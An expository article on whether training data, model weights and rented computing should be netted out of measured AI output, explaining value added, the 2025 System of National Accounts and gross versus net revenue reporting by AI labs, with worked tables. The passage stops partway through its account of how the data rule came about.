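# Double counting in AI value chains: whether training data, model weights and computing should be netted out of measured AI output

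## How GDP avoids counting inputs twice, and what an AI value chain contains

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year, minus the inputs used up in making it. Subtracting these inputs prevents double counting. The price of a bakery's bread covers the flour the bakery bought, so adding the mill's sales to the bakery's sales would count the flour twice.

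Firms in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry sell to one another. A cloud company rents out computing to a developer of AI models, the developer charges a software firm for using a model, and the software firm sells an application to the public. Adding up their sales would count much of the same value more than once. Statisticians have a settled way of subtracting inputs that are used up in production, such as the flour in bread. How well it fits AI is disputed, because some of the main inputs, especially datasets and trained models, remain after use, and a firm can use them again or license them to others.

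### Value added

Statisticians start from gross output, the total sales of all producers. They use costs to estimate the value of anything a producer makes for its own use, and for a shop they count only the margin on the goods it resells. They then subtract each producer's intermediate consumption, meaning the goods and services it used up in production within the period. The remainder is the producer's value added. The value added of all producers in a country sums to GDP after adjusting for taxes and subsidies on products, an adjustment that the arithmetic below leaves out.

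An input counts as used up whether it becomes part of the product or disappears during production. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of drafts for the newest international manual of national accounting, contains an example of each. Grain becomes flour and then bread, while nothing remains of the electricity that ran the oven. Computing is like the electricity, because an hour of work on a rented chip is gone once the hour has passed.

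Suppose five firms operate in a country with no foreign trade. A utility sells power to a cloud firm for 5. The cloud firm sells compute, the computing work done by its chips, to an AI lab for 30, and a data firm sells the lab a data service for 10. The lab sells access to its model to an app maker for 60, and the app maker sells its product to households for 100. No firm holds inventories, and everything the firms buy from each other is used up by the end of the year.

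| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit before depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud firm | 30 | 5 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Data firm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| AI lab | 60 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| App maker | 100 | 60 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Total | 205 | 105 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Sales sum to 205 and GDP is 100. The gap of 105 is entirely repeated counting. Total sales count the utility's 5 four times, in its own revenue and in the prices of compute, model access and the app. They count the value added by the cloud firm and the data firm three times each, the lab's twice and the app maker's once. Multiplying each firm's value added by the number of times it is counted gives 20 + 75 + 30 + 40 + 40, which is 205.

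Statisticians can reach the same 100 in two other ways. Under the expenditure approach, they add up what final buyers spend. Households are the only final buyers here, and they spend 100 on the app. Under the income approach, they add up what people and firms earn from production, here 60 in wages and 40 in profit. Any other split between wages and profit would give the same total, provided that the two sum to each firm's value added.

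The agreement follows from the definitions. van de Ven (2022), in *What's New in the New System of National Accounts*, derives it from the fact that every product has to go somewhere. Output plus imports must equal intermediate consumption plus final consumption, investment and exports. Moving intermediate consumption to the left side and imports to the right gives

output − intermediate consumption = final consumption + investment + exports − imports.

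The left side is GDP by the production approach and the right side is GDP by expenditure. In the example, 205 − 105 = 100. In practice, statisticians estimate each side from different surveys and tax records, and the first estimates seldom match. Reconciling them is a useful check on both.

Total value added also stays the same when firms merge or split, which matters in an industry whose firms keep changing what they buy and what they make themselves. Suppose the lab takes over the cloud firm. The sale of compute for 30 becomes an internal transfer, so total sales fall from 205 to 175. The merged company's value added is 45, the sum of the two firms' earlier 20 and 25, and GDP is still 100. If the lab later sells the cloud business, total sales return to 205 and GDP again does not change. A measure based on sales therefore changes with the boundaries of companies, even when production does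 not.

By the autumn of 2026, news outlets had widely put OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and traced the gap to sales through partners. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and the $70 billion was an attempt to restate its business by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. If the provider's cut is $20, the developer's value added from the sale is at most $80 by either method, and the provider accounts for the other $20. The choice of method therefore affects the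 total revenue of AI companies but not GDP, provided statisticians subtract inputs correctly.

### Investment and depreciation

Producers also buy things that they do not use up within the period. A fixed asset is a product, such as a machine, a building or a piece of software, that a producer uses in production repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. Buying such assets or making them in-house is capital formation, which GDP includes as investment. So whether a product counts as intermediate consumption or capital formation depends on whether the producer uses it for more than a year. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a consultation draft of the new manual's introduction, bases the distinction on whether the producer expects to use the item up completely within the accounting period.

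National accountants settle borderline cases by convention, and some of the conventions look arbitrary. Cheap hand tools such as hammers and saws may count as intermediate consumption although they last for years. Routine repairs are intermediate consumption, but a major renovation that extends a building's life is investment. An employer's spending on staff training is intermediate consumption even though the skills last. The reasoning is that nobody can acquire knowledge for someone else, so learning is not production.

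Statisticians do not subtract investment when they calculate GDP, because the asset is part of what the country produced and, unlike the flour, has not been used up in making another product by the end of the year. Suppose the app maker in the example also buys a machine for 12 from a domestic builder who needs no inputs from other firms, and the machine will last four years. The builder adds 12, the app maker still adds 40, and GDP rises to 112, made up of 100 of household consumption and 12 of investment. If the machine wore out within the year, the one-year test would class the 12 as intermediate consumption, the app maker's value added would fall to 28, and GDP would stay at 100.

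Depreciation is the value that an asset loses in a period through use, ageing or obsolescence. Older manuals call it consumption of fixed capital. GDP minus depreciation is net domestic product (NDP). If the machine loses 3 a year and nothing else changes, NDP is 109 in the first year and 97 in each of the next three. Over the four years, GDP totals 412 and NDP totals 400, which is what households spent on the app. The extra 12 in GDP is the machine, which GDP counts twice by design. It is counted once when the builder sells it and again, gradually, in the app's price, which has to cover the machine's cost.

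According to the drafts that the UK Statistics Authority released, value added should in principle be net of depreciation because depreciation is a cost of production, but it is hard to measure, and analysts have long used the gross figure. The United Nations draft describes net domestic product (NDP) as conceptually superior to GDP and encourages countries to publish both. Klyuev and Tebrake, in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, report International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that NDP is typically 10 to 25 percent below GDP. In the new standard, NDP also excludes the value of the natural resources that a country depletes.

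Firms make many assets for their own use, which accountants call own-account production. These assets are not sold, so statisticians usually value them by the sum of their costs: wages, purchased inputs, depreciation of the equipment used, and a return on capital. Most AI developers train their own models, so any attempt to value those models in the accounts will rely heavily on this method.

### The System of National Accounts

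The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for what statisticians count and how, determines whether a dataset is an input used up in production, like flour, or an investment, like a machine. It is not legally binding, but most countries follow it with little or no modification, which is why their GDP figures are comparable. Its first worldwide edition dates from 1953, and later editions have moved the border between inputs and investment. According to van de Ven, the 1993 edition reclassified computer software and artistic originals as investment, and the 2008 edition did the same for research and development and for databases.

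The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the 2008 version and adds new treatments for matters such as digitalisation. The most important change here is that data which producers use for more than a year now count as an asset, according to slides by Singh (2025). A United Nations background note lists only a handful of recommendations that affect GDP, and includes the recognition of data among those that may have a larger effect.

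The United Nations Statistical Commission unanimously adopted the new version in March 2025. In June, a UN Economic and Social Council resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), recommended that member states use it as the standard for their accounts. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, give a target window of 2029 to 2030 for countries to apply it, with European Union countries likely to start publishing on the new basis in 2029. They note that the timing will vary with money, skills and national circumstances, and that some countries have yet to move even to the 2008 edition. Sanchez-Munez (2026), in *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, gave the same window in January 2026. GDP figures published in 2026 therefore mostly follow the 2008 rules, and the new treatment of data has hardly begun to affect them.

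### From chips to applications

The five-firm example leaves out several links of the real chain. The real chain begins with chips, which manufacturers sell to whoever equips a data centre. Chips and data centres last more than a year, so buying them is capital formation. Some owners use the computing capacity themselves, and others rent it out as a cloud service.

When an AI developer rents compute, it is buying a service, so the expense counts as intermediate consumption. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that Anthropic had revenues of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic rented all of that compute, its value added for the quarter was at most $6 billion, and lower after subtracting its other purchases. Its own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half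 of the year. It has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which is non-cancellable, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX.

The company is also starting to buy chips itself and to equip data centres that others operate, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it plans to have data centres of its own. This makes a considerable difference in the national accounts because statisticians subtract rent on equipment under an ordinary operating lease as intermediate consumption when they calculate value added, but they do not subtract depreciation on equipment that a firm owns. A developer that switches from renting to owning will therefore show higher value added for the same work, and the cloud companies it used to rent from will show less.

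Specialist firms sell AI developers examples that people have written or labelled, often as a continuing service, and publishers license their archives for a fee. These data have a price, unlike the large amounts of text and images that developers gather from the public web without paying, and the conversations and corrections they collect from their own users.

In training, a developer runs data through large numbers of chips to produce a model's weights, the learned numbers that its owner can store as a file and copy. Developers usually train models in-house, so the accounts contain no sale of a trained model, only the wages, the computing bills and whatever value statisticians estimate for the result. Many leading developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them for anyone to download and run, often for free.

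National accountants describe products of this sort with terms developed for films, books and software. The original is the master version of an intellectual product, and a copy is a reproduction that others may use. They count making the original and making copies as separate acts of production. When the owner licenses the original to another producer, the fee is the owner's output and the licensee's intermediate consumption.

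Most developers earn their money by selling inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers. They sell access by subscription or metered use, either directly or through a cloud partner, as in the OpenAI case. App makers build that access into products for households and businesses. Households pay for some of these products and get others free. Whether a purchase at this last stage is final depends on the buyer, so the same subscription is household consumption for a student and intermediate consumption for a law firm.

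This chain contains both rival and non-rival inputs. Electricity and chip time are rival because what one firm uses another cannot, while datasets and weights are non-rival because many people can use them at once without using them up. Statisticians subtract an input on the ground that production has used it up, but a dataset is still complete after ten labs have trained on it. One original can therefore contribute to the prices of many products at the same time, with no obvious share to subtract from each.

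There are three positions on how to treat data, models and computing when measuring AI output. The first is to net out the data, computing and model access that a firm buys as services, because the price of the final product already covers them, just as the price of bread covers flour and electricity. The second is to count datasets and trained models as investment, like machines and software, because they are used in production for more than a year. The third is to measure AI output without netting out inputs, because subtracting them removes most of what AI firms produce for one another and for other businesses, and so hides how much AI the economy makes and uses.

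## The case for netting out: data, computing and model access bought as services

A firm that buys AI as a service usually uses up what it buys straight away. A software company that builds a customer-support product on an AI lab's model pays for each token, a small piece of text or other data that the model processes. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, describe the token as the unit in which Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales. The software company uses the tokens it buys in March to answer customers' questions that month and has none left in April, so the price of its product has to cover their cost. Adding the lab's sales to the software company's sales would count the same tokens twice, like the flour in the bakery's bread.

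Subtracting purchased inputs gives the right total even when a product sells for less than its inputs cost. Suppose the app maker in the five-firm example pays 60 for model access but can sell its app for only 50. Households spend 50, so GDP is 50. The four firms further up the chain still add 60 between them, and the app maker's value added is 50 − 60 = −10, which brings the total to 50. Adding up sales instead gives 155, more than three times what households spent.

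The customer of a pay-per-use service buys answers and does not acquire the lab's weights, which survive every sale. Producing each answer uses up chip time and electricity, so the service is rival even though the model behind it is not.

### The rules for computing and data

The new SNA makes this reasoning a rule. A draft of its chapter on digitalisation, the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, describes cloud computing as computing, storage and software that customers access over a network, on demand and with metered use. The customer may rent a virtual server, a platform for running its own programs, or a finished application. Businesses use these services mainly to produce other goods and services, so most spending on them is intermediate consumption. Model access that a lab sells by the token also fits this description.

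The draft makes an exception for customers that have a long-term contract for dedicated access to a particular server and bear the operating risk. It treats such a customer as the server's economic owner, the party that carries the risks of using an asset and takes the benefits, whoever holds the legal title. Statisticians then treat the contract as a financial lease. They record the server as the customer's asset and the payments as loan repayments, instead of subtracting the payments from the customer's output.

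In the five-firm example, suppose that 12 of the 30 that the lab pays the cloud firm is for servers of this kind. The lab's purchases fall from 40 to 28 and its value added rises from 20 to 32. The cloud firm's sales fall to 18 and its value added to 13, leaving GDP at 100.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". These minimums put much of the risk of idle capacity on Anthropic. To count as an owner under the draft, however, Anthropic would also need dedicated access to a server, which a commitment to spend on cloud services need not include. Its arrangements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, look more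 like ordinary rental, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027.

Anthropic's newer computing deals are closer to ownership. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it used to buy mostly cloud services but increasingly leases computing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company. Anthropic accounts for such leases more like investments in equipment. If it also bears the operating risk, statisticians following the draft would count the equipment as Anthropic's.

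Under the draft, the treatment of a data purchase depends on how long the buyer will use the data and how far the seller limits that use. A right to use a purchased copy for less than a year counts as a service, and a non-exclusive right to consult data for a limited purpose generally does too. Copies that a firm may use freely for longer can count as its assets. Buying information that someone else has derived from data also counts as buying a service. Most live data feeds are therefore intermediate consumption.

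The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, through which the United Nations, the IMF and three other international organisations maintain the SNA, has endorsed a guidance note on AI. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* discusses an autonomous tractor that cannot run without a continuous supply of weather and positioning data. It recommends recording the data subscription as intermediate consumption of whoever uses the AI, here the farmer. The working group rejects adding the cost of the data to the value of the tractor's AI system, because the satellites and databases behind the feed usually serve many other users too. The price of the farmer's grain then covers the cost of the data, just as it covers the cost of fuel.

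A service can still count towards GDP after statisticians subtract it as an input. When a firm pays for model access to write software that it will use for years, statisticians subtract the fee, but they also value the new software at the sum of its costs, including the fee, and count that value as investment. The same happens to computing that a lab rents for training, if statisticians count the trained model as an asset. The case for netting out is therefore strongest for services that go into products sold within the year.

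### Sales that statisticians do not subtract

Netting out applies only to what producers buy for use in production. Suppose the lab in the five-firm example still sells model access worth 60, but the app maker now buys only half of it. Households pay 15 for subscriptions, the government buys 5 and foreign firms buy 10. The app maker sells its app for 70, so its value added is still 40.

| Product | Total sales | Bought by domestic firms | Bought by households | Bought by government | Bought by foreign firms |
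|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data service | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model access | 60 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| App | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 75 | 85 | 5 | 10 |

Statisticians subtract the 75 that domestic firms bought, which leaves a GDP of 100. Half of the lab's sales count directly in that 100, and the other half is included in the price of the app.

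Government purchases get there by a roundabout route. National accountants regard a ministry as a producer, so the model access it buys is formally intermediate consumption. But a ministry gives most of its services away, and statisticians value those services at what they cost to provide. The cost of the model access is thus part of the value of public services, which GDP includes as government consumption. (The table leaves out the ministry's own staff.)

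If an American lab sells model access to a French manufacturer, the full value of this export adds to American GDP, and French statisticians subtract it as an imported input when they calculate the manufacturer's value added. The two countries' combined GDP therefore counts it once. The United Nations draft warns that cloud providers can shift work between data centres in different countries, which makes it hard to know where a computing service was physically produced. Payments are easier to follow. For a country that only imports cloud services, the draft suggests that records of business spending on them could give a reliable estimate of imports.

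To apply the rule, statisticians have to know who the buyers are, but company reports seldom give a full breakdown. Firms seem to account for a good deal of AI revenue. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 enterprise customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

### Gross and net revenue

Two labs can report different revenue from identical business, as with the conflicting figures for OpenAI, so a lab's sales are harder to define in practice than in these examples. Accountants distinguish the principal in a sale, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, from an agent, which only arranges the sale. The principal records the whole price as revenue and the agent records only its own share. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna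 remarks that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the arguments they put to the regulator. Anthropic considers itself the principal when a customer buys its Claude models through a cloud provider. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

The customer again pays $100, of which the cloud provider keeps $20. The table leaves out what the two companies buy from anyone else.

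| Principal | Lab's revenue | Cloud provider's revenue | Sum of revenues | Lab's value added | Cloud provider's value added | Sum of value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cloud provider | 80 | 100 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An analyst who adds up revenues finds $120 of AI sales in one case and $180 in the other, though the customer spent $100 in both.

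News coverage in the autumn of 2026 shows how much confusion the choice of method can cause. In early September, Axios put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, compared with the more than $65 billion that Anthropic expected to reach during the year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion, after its sales to enterprises had more than doubled since July. On October 8, that figure was corrected to $50 billion. A Reuters source quoted in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* said OpenAI had given investors almost the same figure for September. So part of OpenAI's apparent jump in September was growth, but $20 billion of it came from a change of method. If the $70 billion followed Anthropic's practice exactly, that $20 billion is what OpenAI's partners kept.

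It is less clear how much Anthropic's revenue would fall under OpenAI's practice of net reporting. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that the change would lower it by 6 to 10 percent, which would have left Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI on the September figures. The prospectus suggests a larger reduction. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes the company as attributing a rise in one category of expenses in the first half of 2026 mainly to a $2.7 billion increase in fees to channel partners, the firms that help to sell its models. That whole category, including marketing, had come to only $120 million a year earlier, so total fees in the half-year must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives revenue for the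 same six months as $16.286 billion, so the fees were about 17 percent of revenue.

Some of the fees may have gone to partners other than cloud companies. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those three companies had received all of the fees, they would have kept roughly 40 percent of the sales they handled. The figure from Axios' source implies 15 to 25 percent, which seems more plausible for a reseller. Outsiders cannot confirm either share because Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company or how much it earns through each.

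Statisticians can estimate Anthropic's value added without choosing between the gross and net figures. The company's compute and infrastructure expenses for the half-year were $8.95 billion, according to Haranas. Subtracting these and $2.7 billion in fees from the gross figure of $16.3 billion leaves about $4.6 billion. The net figure of $13.6 billion already excludes the fees, so subtracting only the computing expenses gives the same result. The estimate is rough because some of the computing expense is for leased equipment, which statisticians might treat as Anthropic's own and not subtract, and because the company makes other purchases that they would subtract. It also leaves out any value they might assign to models trained during the period.

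### Adding up revenue across the industry

In the same figures, adding up AI revenue layer by layer counts some spending more than once. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion, including what they paid through partners. It passed on $8.95 billion for computing and $2.7 billion in fees. If each payment appears in the recipient's revenue, the three layers together report $27.9 billion, about 70 percent more than the customers spent. The total grows further if the analyst includes the power companies that supply the data centres, or the software firms that build Claude into their own products.

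Zinner notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic and also buy its models for their own use or their own products. A cloud company can thus sell computing to Anthropic, buy back the model's output and sell an office program that relies on it. An analyst who adds "cloud", "model" and "application" revenue would count the same computing three times.

The analyst also cannot reduce the total by a standard percentage, because the overlap changes too quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, compute costs rose by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent, which raises the share to about 58 percent.

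Removing the overlap properly requires knowing what each firm paid each of the others. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, looked for Anthropic's computing purchases in its suppliers' filings. The two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, are not listed separately, and Google's is included in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars. A smaller agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, is named in SpaceX's prospectus. Without the missing figures, an analyst could still use a sound method, either counting only sales to final buyers or adding up value added, but both require information that statistical agencies can demand from firms and outsiders cannot.

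### Circular financing

Critics of AI revenue figures also point to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Zinner describes such links in Anthropic's prospectus. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in computing agreements. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered a further $15 billion, which it releases in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and provides a credit line specifically for the rent.

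These arrangements can raise a supplier's sales, but they do not cause double counting. Suppose a cloud firm buys shares in a lab for 10 and the lab spends the 10 on the cloud firm's computing. The share purchase does not enter GDP, because it exchanges one financial asset for another and produces nothing. The computing appears once, in the cloud firm's revenue. If the lab sells nothing that it made with this computing, its value added falls by 10, offsetting the 10 that the cloud firm and its suppliers gained, so GDP does not change. Netting out thus keeps the circular sale from inflating GDP, unless statisticians value a model trained on that computing at what it cost. In that case, GDP rises by 10 whether or not anyone ever pays to use the model.

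Critics of circular financing worry that a customer would buy less if its supplier stopped funding it. This concerns how long the revenue will last, which an analyst can't learn by removing overlaps between layers. Supplier money looks like a minor part of Anthropic's funding. Google and Amazon invested $15 billion under their 2026 agreements, about a tenth of the $141.1 billion that, according to Rijo, Anthropic had raised by the end of June, although both had also invested earlier.

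Cross-ownership distorts profits as well as sales. Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than it earned from advertising. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion of that loss to convertible notes and similar contracts, which became more expensive to honour as Anthropic's valuation rose. National accountants leave such gains and losses out of GDP because a change in the price of an existing asset is not production.

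### Whether netting out hides AI

The main objection to netting out is that it makes AI nearly invisible in GDP. In the original five-firm example, where the app maker buys all of the lab's output, a table of final spending lists only the app. When a law firm researches its cases with an AI tool, GDP shows only the legal services it sells. If businesses buy most AI, little in the headline figures will be recognisable as AI, however much the economy uses.

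That is a fair description of total GDP, but statisticians also break value added down by industry, which in the five-firm example shows the lab's 20 and the cloud firm's 25. They also compile supply and use tables, which list how much of each product the economy produced and imported, and who bought it. The table of five products above is a simple version of the "use" half. Its row for model access shows all 60 of the lab's sales, including the 30 that went to the app maker, so a reader can see how much AI the economy uses without adding it to GDP.

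The objection is stronger as a criticism of current statistics. A table can have a row for AI only if the standard list of products includes an AI category. Statisticians use an international list called the Central Product Classification, and the working group notes that the version it examined does not mention AI. The working group therefore wants the list updated. It also expects that business surveys will need detailed questions about AI, since firms usually report spending under their own accounting headings. Without these changes, model access is counted within broad categories such as software licensing.

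Cloud computing has already caused a similar problem. When firms owned their servers, each industry's investment figures showed how much computing equipment it used. When firms rent computing, their accounts show only a purchase of services, and the servers count as the cloud industry's investment. The United Nations draft says this complicates analysis of how computing equipment contributes to growth, and suggests adding more detail on cloud services to the product classifications, possibly within a special set of digital supply and use tables.

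Even complete tables would record only what firms pay for AI. If a law firm spends 5 on a research tool and its lawyers handle twice as many cases, the extra output is part of the legal industry's value added, and no row or column attributes it to the tool. Adding the tool's sales to GDP would not reveal the effect either, because those sales are only 5. Some analysts follow gross sales for other reasons, such as forecasting. Measuring what AI does for the firms that buy it requires comparing their output with that of firms that do not use it.

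## The case for counting datasets and models as investment

Flour is subtracted from the value of bread because baking uses it up. Datasets and model weights survive each use, so they are more like the baker's oven, and making an oven counts as investment.

A product does not have to be physical to pass the SNA's one-year test for a fixed asset. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* gives examples of data that pass, such as the sales records that a business uses to forecast demand and the customer details behind a loyalty scheme. By the same test, a collection of text that a lab uses for successive generations of models is an asset. The handbook rules described below come from a draft. A Spanish notice, Info-Europa's *Manual sobre la medición de datos en el Sistema de Cuentas Nacionales* (2026), announced the final edition in February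 2026.

Treating the spending as a running cost would also record production in the wrong years. A lab that trained a model in one year and sold access to it for the next three would appear to produce nothing in the first year and then to earn revenue with few inputs. Counting the model as investment records its production in the year the lab trained it.

A further argument is that the accounts should treat an asset the same way regardless of why a firm built it. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, Santiago Calderón (2026) notes that the accounts have so far treated databases that firms develop for their own use differently from those they develop for sale. Counting both as investment removes this difference.

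### Data and AI in the 2025 SNA

The 2008 SNA treated data as information, which exists whether or not anybody records it, and avoided counting knowledge itself as an asset. It therefore included in a database's value the cost of putting data into the format that the database software requires, but not the cost of acquiring or producing the data. At most, data entered the accounts as part of goodwill, the premium that a buyer pays for a company above the value of its listed assets. Goodwill does not result from production, so it adds nothing to GDP.

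Under the 2025 SNA, data come into being when somebody records the information. The draft of chapter 22, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, defines a data asset as information content that a producer obtains by observing "phenomena" and then records, organises and stores in digital form, and that brings an economic benefit in production. A shopper's visit to a website is a fact that nobody produced, but the site's log of visits is a product. The definition excludes digital records that bring their owner no direct benefit, including by-products of ordinary business. The SNA also leaves out paper records, which the task team considers too small a part of modern production to justify the burden of measuring them. (The adopted text of the SNA is a pre-edited version, which the United Nations intends to replace with a final one.)

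Most data assets are made in-house, and statisticians value them at cost. The cost covers planning, gaining access to the information, and collecting and recording it, but not the effort that went into whatever the data describe. A lab that copies millions of public web pages therefore has a data asset worth what it spent on copying, filtering and storing them, however long the pages took to write. Users who let a platform record their activity produce nothing in the accounts, because giving permission is not production. When a lab keeps its users' conversations for training, only the cost of collecting them counts toward the asset's value.

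Data production ends once the data are fit for use. According to the task team, adding information to a dataset or improving its quality still counts as producing data, but analysing the data or using them to make something else belongs to the next product. In an AI lab, gathering, cleaning and labelling examples would therefore count as data production, while training a model on them would not. The boundary is less clear for pictures and sound. The task team expects most data to consist of letters and numbers and assigns films and recordings to a separate class of artistic originals, though it acknowledges that AI training may change this.

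The 2025 SNA classifies AI as a special type of software. The United Nations draft encourages statisticians to show it as a separate item within a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". An AI system may also include data and hardware, but it counts as software because a program controls it. The definition describes what a program can do, such as recognise, reason and predict, and does not mention weights. A model can do none of this without its weights, so they presumably belong to the software.

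Giving AI its own line has little effect on GDP. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts points out that the 2008 classification already covered AI under software, without naming it. In the group's worldwide consultation on the subject, Germany's respondent said the AI proposals would affect GDP only by recording training data as an asset.

Shortly before the new SNA was adopted, BEA economists took a different view of how to classify AI. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) treat work on AI as producing assets of existing types, such as research and development (R&D), software, and the machinery that makes advanced chips, rather than a separate type of asset. In one of their examples, a telecommunications company uses its own staff and equipment to build an AI customer-service program. They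 record 50 of R&D for developing the AI and 50 of software for the program that uses it, and the company's value added is 100. Recording the whole 100 as AI software would give the same GDP. The drawback of BEA's approach is that readers can't tell how much of the investment was in AI, because the American tables have no product category for AI alone.

### How training costs enter GDP

A hypothetical lab rents compute for 300 and pays its engineers 100 to train a model. It has no other costs and sells nothing that year, and its cloud provider buys nothing from other firms. Statisticians value the model at the sum of its costs, 400, and count it as the lab's output.

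| Firm | Output | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| AI lab | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 400 |

Statisticians subtract the full 300 of compute from the lab's output, but it remains in GDP as part of the model's value. On the expenditure side, the only final product is the model, an investment of 400. On the income side, the engineers earn 100 and the cloud firm's staff and owners earn 300. The example leaves out depreciation on the lab's own equipment and a return on its capital. Including them would raise the model's value and the lab's value added by the same amount.

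If the model did not count as an asset, the lab would have no output that year. Its value added would be 0 − 300 = −300, which would cancel the cloud firm's 300 and leave GDP at zero. The engineers and the cloud firm would still have earned 400 together, but the lab's loss of 400 would offset this. Compute is subtracted as an input whether or not models count as investment, so the only possible disagreement is over whether the lab has an asset at the end of the year.

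The same mechanism applies when a customer pays for the finished product. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The designer's value added is $75 and the AI provider's is $25. The buyer's purchase counts as $100 of investment. The program is valued at its sale price, but nobody has bought the lab's model, so statisticians have to value it by its cost.

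The British respondent to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts accepted its recommendations but said that cost may be a weak proxy for a model's value. The respondent argued that an AI system that refines itself as it learns lacks the link between production cost and final value that other software has. Valuing a model at the sum of its costs does ensure that the accounts record the wages and purchases that went into it, provided that they record each of them only once.

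### One cost in two assets

Suppose the lab also builds a dataset for 100 while its other training costs remain 400, so it spends 500 in all. Since the dataset and the model are both assets, statisticians have to decide where to count the 100.

| Treatment of the data cost | Value of the dataset | Value of the model | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| In the dataset only (the official rule) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
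| In both | 100 | 500 | 600 |

Counting the cost in both places creates 100 of investment that nobody paid for. The usual cross-check, comparing the three approaches to GDP, would not reveal the error. When a firm makes an asset for its own use, statisticians estimate the value once and enter the same number as output and as investment. The excess then appears as profit on the income side, so all three measures rise by the same 100.

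A dataset that a firm sells has a single price, but when statisticians estimate the cost of assets made in-house, they can count the same engineer's salary toward both a dataset and a model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warned in 2010, after R&D had joined software on the list of assets, that the same costs must not enter the value of more than one asset, and the Eurostat-IMF task team repeats that warning. This double counting can happen more often as the accounts recognise more kinds of in-house asset.

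### How the rule came about

The statisticians drafting the rules for AI at first favored including the cost of training datasets in the value of an AI system that a firm makes for itself. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Recording Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* (2021), a draft for the group's November meeting, recommended this treatment. The argument was that a firm selling such a system would set a price high enough to recover its spending on the data, so an in-house system should have a comparable value.

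That was consistent as long as data were not a separate asset, but other experts were preparing to recommend making them one. When the working group consulted statistical offices and central banks around the world in 2022, its draft had already moved the cost of training data from the AI system to data assets. Of 48 respondents, 38 agreed and 10 disagreed.

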